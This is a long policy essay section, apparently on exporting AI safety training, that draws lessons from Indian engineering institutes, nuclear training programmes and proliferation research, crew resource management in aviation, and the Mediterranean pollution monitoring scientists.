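The figures for 2010 come from *Top Talent, Elite Colleges, and Migration* (Choudhury, Ganguli and Gaulé, 2023), which traced 2,470 high scorers for up to eight years. The researchers could not find about a tenth of them and assumed that these people had stayed in India, so the true shares who left may be somewhat higher. Students at the five original IITs were about five percentage points more likely to go abroad for graduate school than equally high scorers who studied elsewhere.

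A name change at another university helps explain why. Banaras Hindu University's engineering college unexpectedly became an IIT but kept the same teachers and courses. Students who had enrolled before the change but graduated with an IIT degree were ten percentage points more likely to migrate than those in earlier years. Foreign universities apparently took the name as a sign of quality. A well-known AI certificate could likewise help a hospital's best engineer leave, even if she learned nothing new from the course.

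### Returnees and networks

By 1972, 132 of Kanpur's 260 academic staff were Indians it had recruited back from abroad. They had more say over the curriculum than any visiting American, and most would stay after the visitors went home. Staff turnover was much lower than at the other IITs. Kanpur's own graduates faced a different choice a few years later, because by then they could settle in America.

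Graduates who stayed in India could also benefit from contact with people trained abroad. Narayana Murthy took up computing as a master's student at Kanpur. He then worked for two MIT-trained Indians, Jashwant Krishnayya and Narendra Patni, whose company had American clients. In 1981 Murthy and six colleagues left Patni's company to found Infosys, now one of India's largest software firms. F. C. Kohli, another MIT graduate, ran its rival Tata Consultancy Services and often hired people with master's degrees from Kanpur.

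Bassett argues that the ability to win American customers set these two firms apart from India's many other computing businesses. Those customers may also have taught the firms how to test and document software, though he does not investigate this.

Networks can also draw people abroad. Choudhury and colleagues found that IIT graduates were more likely to take a computer science PhD at an American department that had more professors from their own institute. The number of professors from other IITs made no such difference, which suggests that personal ties or a particular institute's reputation mattered more to graduates' choice of department than the IIT name.

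IIT Madras kept little of its German sponsor's teaching, but Wittje finds that it is the only one of the original IITs that still has a strong tradition of research with its sponsor country. The technical university at Aachen, which advised Madras from 1966, is still a partner.

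## Safety training abroad in nuclear power and aviation

In nuclear power and aviation, unlike at India's institutes of technology, exporters teach foreigners safety as a separate subject, and inspectors later check whether the trainees practise it. Both industries have decades of results from this training, and some would have dismayed the teachers.

### The American reactor schools

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower offered American help to countries that wanted nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, a policy known as Atoms for Peace. The *Special Report on the U.S. Interim Program to Develop Peaceful Uses* (1954) described plans to set up a reactor school for friendly countries, help them build research reactors and supply the enriched material the reactors needed. Like the American AI packages, the offer combined equipment, supplies and technical help.

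Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, opened its international school on peaceful uses of nuclear energy in March 1955 with 40 students from 20 countries, all from industry. The school taught 800 people before it closed in 1965, according to Argonne's *International School focused on peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (1996). Eisenhower hoped the first class would take home "a new understanding of the friendship that all America feels" as well as nuclear science, according to Time's *Education*.

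Safety was a small part of the syllabus. Saxe (1955), an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, circulated a draft contract for a five-month course to prepare students for Argonne. The contract lists eight subjects, including reactor physics, metallurgy, and instrumentation and control. Only one of the eight, radiation hazards, is mainly about danger. That proportion is close to the share of lectures on AI safety and governance in the 2026 Shanghai course, though the list does not show how long students spent on each subject.

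The students may have learned more about safety in the laboratory. The draft contract required the college to follow the Commission's health and safety rules and to admit its inspectors. Students handling radioactive material there would have worked under the same rules as American staff.

At Argonne, students also helped run a small training reactor called Argonaut. Argonne National Laboratory's *The Hazards of the Argonaut Reactor (Summary Report)* explains that the reactor's designers expected universities and less specialised institutions to use the same model, so they made it self-limiting, meaning that a surge in power tends to stop itself. This protected students from their own mistakes, as built-in checks in X-ray software can protect a hospital.

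Safety later became a speciality. The Commission planned separate courses in evaluating reactor hazards and supervising reactors, according to *United States Training of Foreign Nationals in Nuclear Science and Engineering*. The year-long hazards course was due to start in February 1959 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with only 10 to 15 students. By 1964 these were the two subjects of Oak Ridge's advanced programme, which still admitted foreign engineers, according to an announcement in Physics Today, *Reactor Technology* (1964).

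Oak Ridge's reactor school closed in 1965 after teaching more than a thousand Americans and foreigners. It closed partly because atomic agencies in several other countries had opened schools of the same type, according to Physics Today's *Reactor school closes* (1965). Institutions abroad had thus adopted the American model, but they may not have taught hazards evaluation, since a country could copy the lessons on reactor design and leave out the rest.

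### MIT and the shah's engineers

A research reactor in Tehran stood idle for nearly a decade because Iran lacked people to run it, according to Brookings' *Sixty Years of Atoms for Peace and Iran's Nuclear Program*. In 1974 the shah announced that he wanted 20 power reactors within 20 years. The following year Iran's new atomic energy organisation agreed with MIT on a special master's programme.

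The Harvard Crimson's *MIT Student Coalition Attacks Nuclear Training* gives the terms as the protesters understood them. MIT would take 23 Iranians in 1975 and another 23 a year later, each for two years, at $10,000 a year:

46 students × 2 years × $10,000 = $920,000

Vaez and Sadjadpour report in their history of the Iranian programme that MIT also received a $20 million endowment in return for its help, which would be about twenty times the fees.

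The Iranian government proposed candidates, and the MIT professor Kent Hansen flew to Tehran to choose among them. The students agreed to work for Iran's atomic energy organisation for at least two years after their training.

MIT students voted against the programme in a referendum, and the linguist Noam Chomsky, who taught there, accused MIT of "leasing the nuclear engineering department to the shah". According to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2007), Hansen insisted that MIT had not lowered its standards.

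The shah fell in 1979 and the exchange ended. Some of the students went home, and several became key figures in the Islamic Republic's nuclear programme, according to *Iranian Nuclear Scientists Studied in U.S* (2007), a Physics Today summary of a Boston Globe article. Vaez and Sadjadpour name Ali Akbar Salehi, who headed the atomic energy organisation and later became foreign minister. The training succeeded by the usual measures, because the graduates reached senior positions and used what they had learned. But they did so for a government hostile to the United States, in a programme that Western governments suspected was intended to produce a bomb.

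American officials had worried about the shah's own intentions in the 1970s, according to the National Security Archive (2009), so the revolution was not the only risk. An exporter that trains people for thirty-year careers has to consider future governments as well as the current one.

In 2015 Salehi negotiated limits on Iran's nuclear programme with the American energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, who had begun teaching at MIT when Salehi was a graduate student there. *Alumni Diplomacy* (Robin, 2015), citing a radio interview, reports that Moniz brought him some MIT souvenirs. In Haas's terms, the two men probably had the same notions of validity and could check each other's physics, but they did not have a common policy aim.

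### Did nuclear help spread the bomb?

Political scientists have studied whether such help leads to weapons. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building weapons, especially if they also faced security threats. Fuhrmann concludes that even help that seems harmless, such as training scientists, raises the risk. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied technical assistance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear work. They linked weapons programmes to aid on the fuel cycle, which includes enriching uranium and reprocessing used fuel.

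Under the proposed mechanism, a government that already employs nuclear engineers can start a weapons programme more cheaply and quickly, so a lesser threat may be enough to justify one. In a post for the Council on Foreign Relations, Fuhrmann cites North Korean scientists trained by the Soviet Union and South African scientists trained by the United States. South Africa pursued nuclear weapons from 1974 to 1990, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *South Africa Nuclear Overview*.

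But an agreement can cover training, reactors and fuel together, so their effects are hard to separate. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. In his thesis, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann says this reactor made the test possible. Indian engineers also needed knowledge, but they could not have carried out the test without plutonium. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek civilian help.

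Matthew Kroenig, a critic of Fuhrmann, was one of four scholars who replied to him in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). In his own work, Kroenig limits the charge to sensitive assistance, such as technology for reprocessing fuel. If he is right, a course in reactor operation would be much less dangerous than one in plutonium chemistry. The distinction was not always clear in the 1950s. One of the eight subjects in Saxe's draft contract was "separation processes", which can include extracting plutonium from used fuel.

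Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, counts 28 countries that built or inherited power reactors and did not pursue weapons between 1945 and 2009. He finds only five, or 15% of the combined 33, where an energy programme came before a weapons programme: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. He also finds no significant difference between countries with and without energy programmes in how likely they were to pursue weapons.

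Miller accepts that an energy programme makes it technically easier to build a bomb, but argues that it also brings political restraints. Foreign companies and inspectors visit, so a secret weapons programme is easier to detect. Sanctions also do more damage, because only 12 countries made fuel rods for the most common kind of reactor, while 31 had operating nuclear power. These restraints come with imported reactors and fuel, so a country that sent students abroad without building a reactor would escape most of them. Iraq and Israel pursued weapons without any power reactors, though their scientists still needed training in physics. Miller's result is therefore less reassuring about training than about reactors.

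Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, argues that training can hold back a weapons programme. He draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that unhappy members of an organisation can leave, complain or stay loyal. Scientists with foreign contacts can more easily find jobs abroad and are harder for a dictator to intimidate. Under Tito, Yugoslavia received generous help from the United States, the Soviet Union and western Europe at a time when controls were minimal. Many of its scientists objected or left, and the nuclear programme eventually collapsed. This is a single case, though Hymans chose it as a hard test because Yugoslavia received so much help. He also cites statistical models by Philipp Bleek, some of which link civilian assistance to a lower chance of acquiring weapons, but Bleek suspected that some omitted factor explained the result.

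The Comptroller General of the United States, Congress's chief auditor, had also examined foreign training in *Difficulties In Determining If Nuclear Training Of Foreigners Contributes To Weapons Proliferation*. Those difficulties remain, because the studies count agreements, reactors and aid projects, and few of them follow the trainees.

For AI safety, this dispute matters most where engineers learn to test models for dangerous abilities. An engineer who learns to check whether a model can break into a power station's computers also practises making a model attempt it. A course could teach the method on harmless targets and keep the most revealing test questions private. The nuclear comparison is weaker once someone has the skills, because a bomb also requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which inspectors can count, whereas anyone can copy a capable model after its developer publishes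 it for download.

### Safety culture after Chernobyl

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, during a test of its emergency power supply. INSAG, an advisory group to the IAEA, reviewed the accident that year and used the phrase "safety culture" for what the plant had lacked. Other organisations took up the phrase before anyone had defined it carefully. In *Safety Culture* (1991), usually called INSAG-4, INSAG defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority.

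INSAG divided responsibility for safety among three groups. Governments and company boards set safety policy and fund it. Managers define who is responsible for what, train their staff, and reward or correct them. Individuals should have a questioning attitude, work carefully and communicate well. The 1991 guidance also has long lists of questions for reviewers to ask each group, so that they can discuss a vague ideal in specific terms with a particular manager.

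At the hospital that buys X-ray software, a radiographer with a questioning attitude might ask why the software has found no tuberculosis for three days. A careful approach would mean holding back its results until someone knew the answer. But she will probably stay silent if the director treats such questions as obstruction, which is why INSAG did not address its advice only to individuals.

INSAG's first review of Chernobyl put heavy blame on the operators. Its 1992 review gave more weight to the reactor's design, in which inserting the control rods could briefly raise the power under certain conditions. The designers knew of this danger but had not made it clear to the operators, and training in good attitudes could not have taught them about it. A hospital is in a similar position if a vendor knows that its software fails on images from one type of X-ray machine but doesn't tell its customers.

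The IAEA's *3rd Intl. Conf. on Nuclear Knowledge Management* (2016) still pairs technical expertise with a strong safety culture as things that countries must develop and maintain. But the agency is in an awkward position as a teacher. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, observes that it is supposed to help countries build nuclear power, prevent its military use and improve safety, with no clear order of priority.

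### Training by today's reactor suppliers

Companies that sell reactors to countries new to nuclear power have to train hundreds of people before the plant opens. Participants at an IAEA conference organised with the government of the United Arab Emirates discussed how some countries must develop their own expertise from scratch, while others only have to expand existing courses. The table compares three projects.

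| Host and plant | Supplier | Main training route | National regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, Akkuyu | Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company | Degrees at Russian universities, then practice at Russian plants | Nuclear Regulatory Authority, created in 2018 |
| Bangladesh, Rooppur | Rosatom | Courses in Russia and at the plant | Bangladesh Atomic Energy Regulatory Authority, created in 2013 |
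| United Arab Emirates, Barakah | Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) | Training in South Korea, then on simulators in the Emirates | Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation, created in 2009 |

Rosatom is building Akkuyu under an agreement that also gives it ownership of the plant and responsibility for running it, so Turkish graduates of Russian universities will work for a subsidiary of the company that arranged their education. The Turkish regulator is the main national check on both the plant and its training. In Bangladesh, by contrast, a state company will run Rooppur, but the regulator has drawn on advice from its Russian counterpart. This is sensible for a young agency with an unfamiliar reactor, because the Russian inspectors know the design best. However, the people who teach the operators and those who advise the regulator may overlook the same problems.

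The Emirates drew on more sources. KEPCO trained operators, while the regulator recruited experienced foreign staff and set its own requirements. The Gulf Nuclear Energy Infrastructure Institute opened in 2011 at what is now Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi, with support from the American government, Sandia National Laboratories and Texas A&M University. It teaches young professionals about safety, security and safeguards (the inspections and accounting that keep nuclear material out of weapons). The United States did not sell the Barakah reactors, so the institute's teachers had less commercial reason to praise them. American policy still mattered, because the Emirates had promised Washington in a 2009 agreement not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. Some graduates may have learned at the institute that enrichment is unwise, but their government had committed not to enrich before the institute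 opened.

The delay at Barakah showed the regulator's power. The first reactor was due to start in 2017. In 2018 the Emirati company in charge moved the date to the end of 2019 or early 2020, saying the operators needed time to complete their preparations and obtain approvals. The regulator issued the operating licence in February 2020. Without it, the reactor could not start, even if the operators had training certificates.

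International reviewers also check whether trainees do what they were taught, for example by watching a shift in the control room. The IAEA sends teams of foreign specialists to examine how a plant operates or how a regulator does its job. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which the industry founded in 1989 after Chernobyl, reviews plants before they start. Neither organisation has a regulator's power to close a plant. WANO keeps its reviews confidential, which encourages candour but gives the public less information.

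Independent checks also matter because exporters do not always follow the safety practices they teach. In February 2012 the Kori 1 reactor in South Korea lost all power for 12 minutes, and managers hid the incident for about a month. Later that year South Korean officials revealed that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of parts. A Korean instructor in the Emirates could still have taught honest reporting well during those months, but the trainees would have had reason to wonder how seriously the company took it.

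### Teaching crews to question the captain

Airlines learned from accidents that it is dangerous when subordinates don't speak up. In December 1978 a United Airlines captain circled near Portland, Oregon, while the crew dealt with a landing-gear fault. The other two crew members knew that fuel was running low but did not warn the captain firmly enough. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. American investigators recommended training captains in participative management and other crew members in assertiveness.

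NASA held a workshop on the subject in 1979, and United began a full course in 1981. The method, which became known as crew resource management (CRM), teaches crews to use everything available to them, including one another. In a typical exercise, the crew is in a simulator with a developing fault, and the captain is concentrating on the wrong thing. The first officer practises stating the concern, proposing an action and, if necessary, taking control. An instructor then reviews a recording with the crew.

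*Team Training in the Skies* (2001), by Eduardo Salas and colleagues, reviewed 58 studies of such courses. Participants generally liked them, learned the content and often behaved better in simulators or on flights. The researchers could not establish whether the courses prevented accidents, because crashes are so rare that an airline could go ten years without one even if its course were useless.

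### One course in many countries

Robert Helmreich and Ashleigh Merritt, psychologists at the University of Texas, surveyed pilots in many countries about command, rules, stress and automation. In *Culture at Work in Aviation and Medicine* (1998), they describe a professional culture shared by pilots almost everywhere. Pilots were proud of their work and tended to believe that stress and fatigue did not affect their judgement. Their views differed by country on whether juniors should question a captain and how strictly crews should follow written procedures.

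Merritt's *Culture in the Cockpit* (2000) used answers from about 9,400 male airline pilots in 19 countries to test whether national differences that the Dutch researcher Geert Hofstede had found among IBM employees also appeared among pilots. One of these is power distance, the degree to which people accept that authority is unequal. The broad pattern did appear. Pilots everywhere learn similar technical procedures, and many fly the same aircraft, but this common training had not erased the influence of their national cultures.

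American course designers assumed that first officers would value directness and that good captains would welcome it. In a country with high power distance, the same exercises could seem to teach rudeness. But in the surveys, pilots from the United States and similar countries were less attached to written procedures, even though they were more comfortable speaking up. Safe flying requires both speaking up and following procedures.

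*The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) reports that the early courses met resistance in the United States too. Some pilots dismissed them as charm school or an attempt to change their personalities. A small group came out with worse attitudes, and improvements faded without refresher training. The article recommends presenting CRM as a way to manage error. When mistakes are treated as normal, a captain loses less face if the first officer points one out.

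In Acharya's terms, a respected local captain can graft the new duty to speak up onto older ideas about loyalty and protecting the group. An AI course could do the same. Junior engineers who are told to challenge the hospital director may stay politely silent. A trainer might do better with a rule that the youngest person present must name one reason to delay the software before each approval meeting ends, because speaking up would then be an act of obedience.

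The surveys record only pilots' answers, and a pilot who approves of questioning captains may still keep quiet at 200 metres in bad weather. National averages also hide large differences between airlines and between individuals.

### What changed at Korean Air

Korean Air is the usual example of a culture problem that training solved. In August 1997 one of its jets hit a hill while approaching Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the captain's poor briefing and execution of the approach, and the other two crew members' failure to monitor and challenge him effectively. The first officer called for the crew to abandon the landing only seconds before impact. In December 1999 a Korean Air cargo jet crashed after take-off from London Stansted. The captain's attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is level, had failed. The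 first officer's was working, but he said nothing as the aircraft rolled onto its side.

Malcolm Gladwell's popular book *Outliers* (2008) attributes the airline's record largely to Korean deference and its recovery to a programme that made pilots work in English, a language with fewer markers of rank. The timing fits, but the airline changed a great deal in the same few years:

- Delta Air Lines suspended its ticket-sharing agreement in 1999, and the South Korean government penalised the airline and restricted new routes.
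- The founding chairman stepped down after public criticism from the country's president.
- Korean Air hired David Greenberg, a former Delta executive, to run flight operations, and handed much of its pilot training to a company affiliated with Boeing.
- Managers changed how they promoted pilots, giving less weight to seniority and military background, and replaced older aircraft.
- In 2001 the US Federal Aviation Administration lowered South Korea's safety rating for several months, which put pressure on the national regulator as well.

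The improvement itself is too large to be luck. Leaving out attacks on its aircraft, Korean Air had about one fatal accident every four years from 1980 to 1999. At that rate it would have expected about six in the next 25 years, and it had none. The chance of that happening at an unchanged rate is

e^(−25/4) ≈ 0.002, or about one in 500.

The calculation cannot show how much each change contributed, and accident rates were also falling at other airlines. Training probably helped, because it addressed specific failures that investigators had found. But alongside the course, the airline had new managers who wanted crews to speak up, and foreign partners and regulators who could cost it money if crews did not. A first officer who challenged his captain in 2003 had much more support than one who had taken an identical course in 1995.

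### Licences, inspections and reports

In nuclear power and aviation, training courses operate alongside other institutions. The table compares these institutions with the conditions the hospital engineer is likely to face.

| | Reactors and airlines | X-ray software at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Operators and pilots pass practical tests and repeat them regularly | A vendor's certificate is often optional and may rest on multiple-choice questions |
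| Inspection | Officials can watch people at work and stop operations | A regulator may approve the software without seeing how the hospital uses it |
| Reporting | Staff report near misses as well as accidents | A radiologist may correct an error and tell nobody |

Licensing counters forgetting by sending pilots back to the simulator many times in the five years after a crew resource management (CRM) course. A practical licence for hospital engineers could require them to use a set of 500 images to find a planted fault, such as software that misses most cases in HIV-positive patients.

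Inspections help trained engineers put what they learned into practice. Suppose an engineer wants three months of parallel testing, but her director wants the software running by Monday. Her training helps her argue for the tests, but the director has more reason to agree if an inspector will ask for the results.

Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system for American pilots and air traffic controllers to report their own mistakes. People admit to errors that no inspector saw because NASA is not the regulator and because those who report promptly get some protection from penalties for unintentional violations. Training departments use the reports as teaching examples. Hospitals could learn from one another in the same way. A hospital that finds two missed cases from an old X-ray machine might blame bad luck, but 30 reports from 15 hospitals with the same machine would reveal the fault.

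Several features of nuclear power and aviation do not carry over to AI. Pilots and nuclear operators can be hurt if something goes wrong, but a programmer abroad is in no danger when their X-ray software misses a case of tuberculosis. A missed case is also harder to notice than a plane crash.

Aircraft and reactors also change slowly. A pilot needs separate approval for each main type of aircraft, and each type stays largely the same for years. An AI vendor can replace the model behind a hospital's software overnight, so an engineer's knowledge of its weaknesses may be outdated while her certificate is still valid. Under aviation's rule, each major update would count as a new type, which is another reason for the hospital to rerun its test images.

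The number of sites is another difficulty. A national regulator can station inspectors at a country's only nuclear plant, but not at every clinic, school and bank that uses AI. It would have to inspect only the uses where errors do the most harm and rely on reports for the rest.

Foreign pressure also works unevenly. Korean Air needed access to American airports, and most reactors need imported fuel, so outsiders could insist on standards that training alone could not enforce. A hospital that uses a foreign cloud service depends similarly on its supplier. But if the hospital runs a downloaded model on its own computers, only its managers or its country's regulator can make it stop using the model.

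## Mediterranean pollution scientists as an epistemic community

Licences and inspections back up safety training in aviation and nuclear power. The scientists who began measuring Mediterranean pollution in the mid-1970s had no such powers and could only try to persuade their governments. In *Do Regimes Matter?*, Haas (1989) argues that they succeeded, and much of the theory of epistemic communities rests on this case.

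### How the monitoring programme worked

In the early 1970s, officials around the Mediterranean worried about pollution but had few measurements of it. They concentrated on oil from ships, which anyone could see. In 1974 they turned to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which drew up a broader plan with the help of forty marine experts. Governments adopted it in 1975 as the Mediterranean Action Plan. Seventeen countries were taking part by 1978, according to *Mediterranean Action Plan*, an interim evaluation in the journal *Science*. The participants included Greece and Turkey, whose relations were hostile.

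The plan's research programme, MED POL, started with pilot projects because the region had too few trained scientists and equipped laboratories for a full survey. UNEP's *Co-ordinated Mediterranean Pollution Monitoring and Research Programme (MED POL)-Phase I* (1984) describes 13 of them. Each government named the research centres that would take part. UNEP supplied training and equipment, and gave most of its resources to the laboratories that needed them most.

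The laboratories also needed common methods. Suppose scientists in Marseille and Alexandria both measure mercury in red mullet. Mercury tends to build up as a fish grows, so a laboratory that buys larger fish will find more mercury, even if the water is no dirtier. Different tissues also hold different amounts. The laboratories have to agree on the species, size and tissue before they can compare their coasts.

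They also have to check their instruments and technique. In an intercalibration exercise, a coordinator sends every laboratory a portion of the same material without revealing how much mercury it contains. A laboratory that reports 140 nanograms per gram when the true figure is 100 has a problem to fix. For more than thirty years, a marine laboratory of the International Atomic Energy Agency in Monaco ran these checks and trained the staff who did badly. UNEP reported that at a meeting in the 1990s, many of MED POL's national coordinators called such exercises essential, both for reliable data and for helping laboratories with practical difficulties.

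MED POL moved from pilot projects to long-term monitoring in 1981. UNEP/MAP's *Report of the Meeting* (1981) records that a working group of scientists and officials reviewed the criteria for national monitoring and the reference methods for pollution studies.

### What the governments signed

In 1976 the governments signed the Barcelona Convention, a general treaty against pollution of the Mediterranean. They put the detailed rules in separate agreements called protocols. The first two covered dumping from ships and aircraft, and cooperation after oil spills and other emergencies.

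A 1980 protocol dealt with pollution from land, including sewage pipes, factory waste, rivers and fallout from the air. This was more awkward for governments because it meant regulating their own cities and industries instead of passing ships. The protocol came into force in 1983.

Its requirements were loose. It listed substances to control but set no emission limits or deadlines, as Kütting points out in *Distinguishing Between Institutional and Environmental Effectiveness in International Environmental Agreements*. Governments promised to adopt guidelines and standards gradually, so a country could formally comply for years while a chemical plant discharged as much mercury as before.

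### Haas's argument

Haas explains the plan's influence in four steps:

1. Scientists who worked together on pollution came to share a diagnosis. The sea's problems went well beyond oil from ships, and governments would have to control many pollutants from many sources.
2. The plan gave these specialists money, equipment and standing at home. Governments began to consult them or appoint them to new environmental agencies.
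3. The specialists used this influence to press for stronger controls, in alliance with like-minded people in other countries and at UNEP.
4. Governments in which they were strong took a larger part in the plan and adopted more thorough controls, so national policies grew more alike.

The scientists agreed on a diagnosis, but an influential part of that agreement came before the laboratories had the data to support it. An early MED POL study estimated that up to 80% of the pollution came from land. According to Frantzi and Lovett (2008), in *Is science the driving force in the operation of environmental regimes?*, the study used rapid estimation instead of measurements, and UNEP later withdrew the report because of errors. Its main conclusion had still alarmed governments.

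Haas's main evidence is that governments became the plan's firmest supporters in countries where the specialists were strong and did less where they were weak. In his account, Algeria and Egypt both became more supportive as specialists gained influence. The table lists some of what four governments did, along with other possible reasons for it.

| Country | What the government did | Other possible reasons |
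|---|---|---|
| France | Set up an environment ministry in 1971 and joined the 1980 protocol in 1982 | It had its own experts before the plan began, and European law |
| Greece | Joined the protocol in 1987 | It entered the European Community in 1981 and depends on tourism |
| Algeria | Passed a general environmental law and joined the protocol in 1983 | A new president took office in 1979 |
| Egypt | Set up an environmental agency in 1982 and joined the protocol in 1983 | An Egyptian scientist, Mostafa Tolba, was head of UNEP |

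France is weak evidence for the effect of training, because it would probably have controlled some pollution without UNEP's help. Algeria is much better evidence. In the early 1970s its president, Houari Boumediene, said he would oppose improving the environment if it meant less bread for Algerians. About a decade later, Algeria and Egypt gave the 1980 protocol the last two ratifications it needed to come into force. Greece took almost four years longer to ratify, even though it had beaches to protect and hosted the plan's secretariat in Athens. Ratification is a crude measure, though, because it records a government's promise rather than how much it pollutes.

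### Rival explanations

Haas rejected the rival explanation that French power held the plan together. France was the region's leading state, with strong marine science and an interest in influencing its neighbours. But under that explanation, the rules should have concentrated on the pollutants France cared about, and cooperation should have weakened as French dominance declined. Haas found that support grew instead, in France and in weaker states. He also rejected the idea that the rich northern countries had imposed their wishes on the south, because the negotiations ended in a compromise between the two.

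Financial incentives are harder to dismiss as an explanation for why countries joined the Mediterranean Action Plan. In *The effectiveness of the Mediterranean Action Plan*, Skjærseth (2002) argues that poorer countries had reasons to join that had little to do with the sea. They received training and monitoring equipment, which UNEP paid for until 1979. The plan also gave hostile governments a place to meet. Free equipment cannot be the whole explanation, because governments kept taking part after 1979, when they had to contribute to a common fund according to their wealth. But the benefits may still have been worth a modest contribution.

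Governments might also have acted from self-interest. Much of the pollution from land stays near the coast that produces it, so even without a treaty, a country has reason to treat its sewage to protect its own swimmers, fishermen and hotels. Haas could reply that these interests existed before 1975, but governments could not act on them until someone told them what was in the water and where it came from. Separating the two explanations would require comparing countries with similar coasts and tourist industries but specialists of different strength, and with fewer than twenty countries, good pairs are scarce.

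European law is a strong rival explanation for pollution control on the northern shore. Kütting notes that the negotiators took the 1980 protocol's lists of substances from European Community legislation and from similar rules for the north-east Atlantic. The Mediterranean scientists therefore did not choose all the targets themselves. European requirements have since multiplied. *Tackling pollution*, a legal study, lists several European directives that apply to marine pollution alongside the protocol, including the Water Framework Directive of 2000. If a Greek city built a treatment plant in 2005, European law would be a more likely reason than scientists' training in measuring mercury.

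This explanation does not work for Algeria or Egypt, because Community law did not bind them. The law could still have affected them indirectly, since their negotiators signed a protocol that included European lists.

### Whether the pollution fell

Nobody knows from MED POL's data whether the sea became cleaner. Frantzi and Lovett examined the results from 1975 to 1993. Laboratories in 16 countries had tested about 10,000 samples for mercury, lead and other trace elements, but the samples came from 812 sites and 74 species:

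10,000 ÷ 812 ≈ 12 samples per site in 19 years

At 727 of the sites, scientists had made fewer than 25 observations in total. The best record for mercury, from a research centre in Haifa, had 98 observations of one kind of fish over six years and showed no clear trend. For PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, the best record had 16 observations over three years.

A narrower programme could have done better with the same number of samples. If scientists had chosen 20 sites and tested 25 fish of one species and size at each every year, they would have needed

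20 × 25 × 19 = 9,500 samples

and would have had 20 continuous records. But far fewer laboratories would have taken part. UNEP was trying to build up science throughout the region as well as measure the sea, and the two aims called for different designs.

The programme's effect on the laboratories is easier to see. MED POL introduced marine monitoring to governments that had no environment ministry, and taught quality control when few people in the region knew about it. Many countries kept up the monitoring but not the sharing of results. Only 11 of the 21 countries signed monitoring agreements with MED POL between 1999 and 2004, although most of the others ran their own programmes. Scientists told Frantzi and Lovett that funding was unreliable and governments did not want to bind themselves. EU members also had to report to Brussels in a different format, which gave them little reason to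 do the work twice. So countries can keep one part of a norm and drop another, even after 25 years of cooperation.

By then governments were making policy without much help from the monitoring data. In 1997 they adopted a programme with the dates and targets that the 1980 protocol lacked. Each country then drew up a national plan, with 2003 as the baseline for its reductions. Governments had no measurements for most sources, so they calculated the discharges from standard factors, such as the typical amount of a pollutant that a certain kind of factory releases.

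Frantzi and Lovett conclude that Haas's theory explains how the plan began but not how it operates now. They found that it lacks a permanent scientific board to bring results to the governments' meetings, which the comparable agreements for the Baltic and the north-east Atlantic have. In *What determines the institutional performance of environmental regimes?*, Frantzi likewise judges the plan successful when governments created it but inadequate later. Plan Bleu (2019), the plan's research centre in France, reports that governments have tried since 2008 to widen the monitoring to whole ecosystems.

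Kütting is more critical, arguing that scholars have treated cooperation itself as success and given too little attention to whether the agreed measures could clean up the sea. For example, the early protocols covered dumping and accidents but not the oil that tankers routinely discharged during loading and unloading. Her criticism of the plan is fair, but it does not refute Haas. He was explaining why governments changed their policies, and experts can persuade governments to adopt a policy that turns out to be too weak.

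### Do governments choose experts who already agree with them?

Governments chose which laboratories joined MED POL and which scientists to promote. A minister who already wanted cleaner beaches could have hired ecologists to help. The ecologists' influence would then be a result of the policy rather than its cause. This is the selection effect again, among advisers instead of trainees.

Cross collects several criticisms. Ronald Krebs asks whether experts' views merely reflect their careers and their countries' interests, and doubts that leaders consult them on basic political questions. David Toke argues that governments may understand a crisis better than outside experts do. James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop think that experts have to build coalitions and bargain like everyone else, so their knowledge alone does not explain their success. Dunlop adds that Haas never made clear which of the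 four things members share matters most.

In his 1992 introduction, Haas concedes that leaders sometimes seek advice to justify a policy they already want, in which case the experts may only work out the details. His defense of the Mediterranean case depends on timing. If Algeria's government changed its position after the specialists gained influence, it cannot simply have picked them to defend its old one. A critic could reply that the new president changed his mind before appointing the specialists. A list of laws and dates cannot establish which came first, though minutes and letters from the ministries might.

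The shift in focus from ships to land-based pollution is probably better evidence for Haas. Governments were first worried about tanker oil, which they could blame on shipping companies. Their advisers then told them that most of the pollution came from their own towns and factories. A government that chose experts for their agreeable opinions would hardly have asked for that advice. Still, governments accepted this finding in a protocol that committed them to little, since it set no limits or deadlines.

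Cross replies to critics that it does not matter who brings a group of experts together. The US government picked the American arms control specialists who later helped shape the 1972 treaty on missile defences, but they developed a programme of their own. She suggests looking for signs of independence, such as whether members meet outside work and whether a committee achieves more than its formal job requires. Senior military officers in the European Union, for instance, sometimes skip a meeting and send a deputy to read out their instructions when their governments have told them to oppose a consensus.

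Cross also proposes that a community's influence depends on its cohesion, which she would judge by its members' selection and training, the frequency and quality of their meetings, their professional norms and their common culture. This makes training a possible source of political influence as well as skill. But this is a hypothesis, and researchers would have to measure cohesion before they knew whether a group had succeeded, or they might see close ties in every group that did. Her reply also leaves part of the selection problem unsolved, because officers can be independent of their own governments and still recommend what most governments already planned to do.

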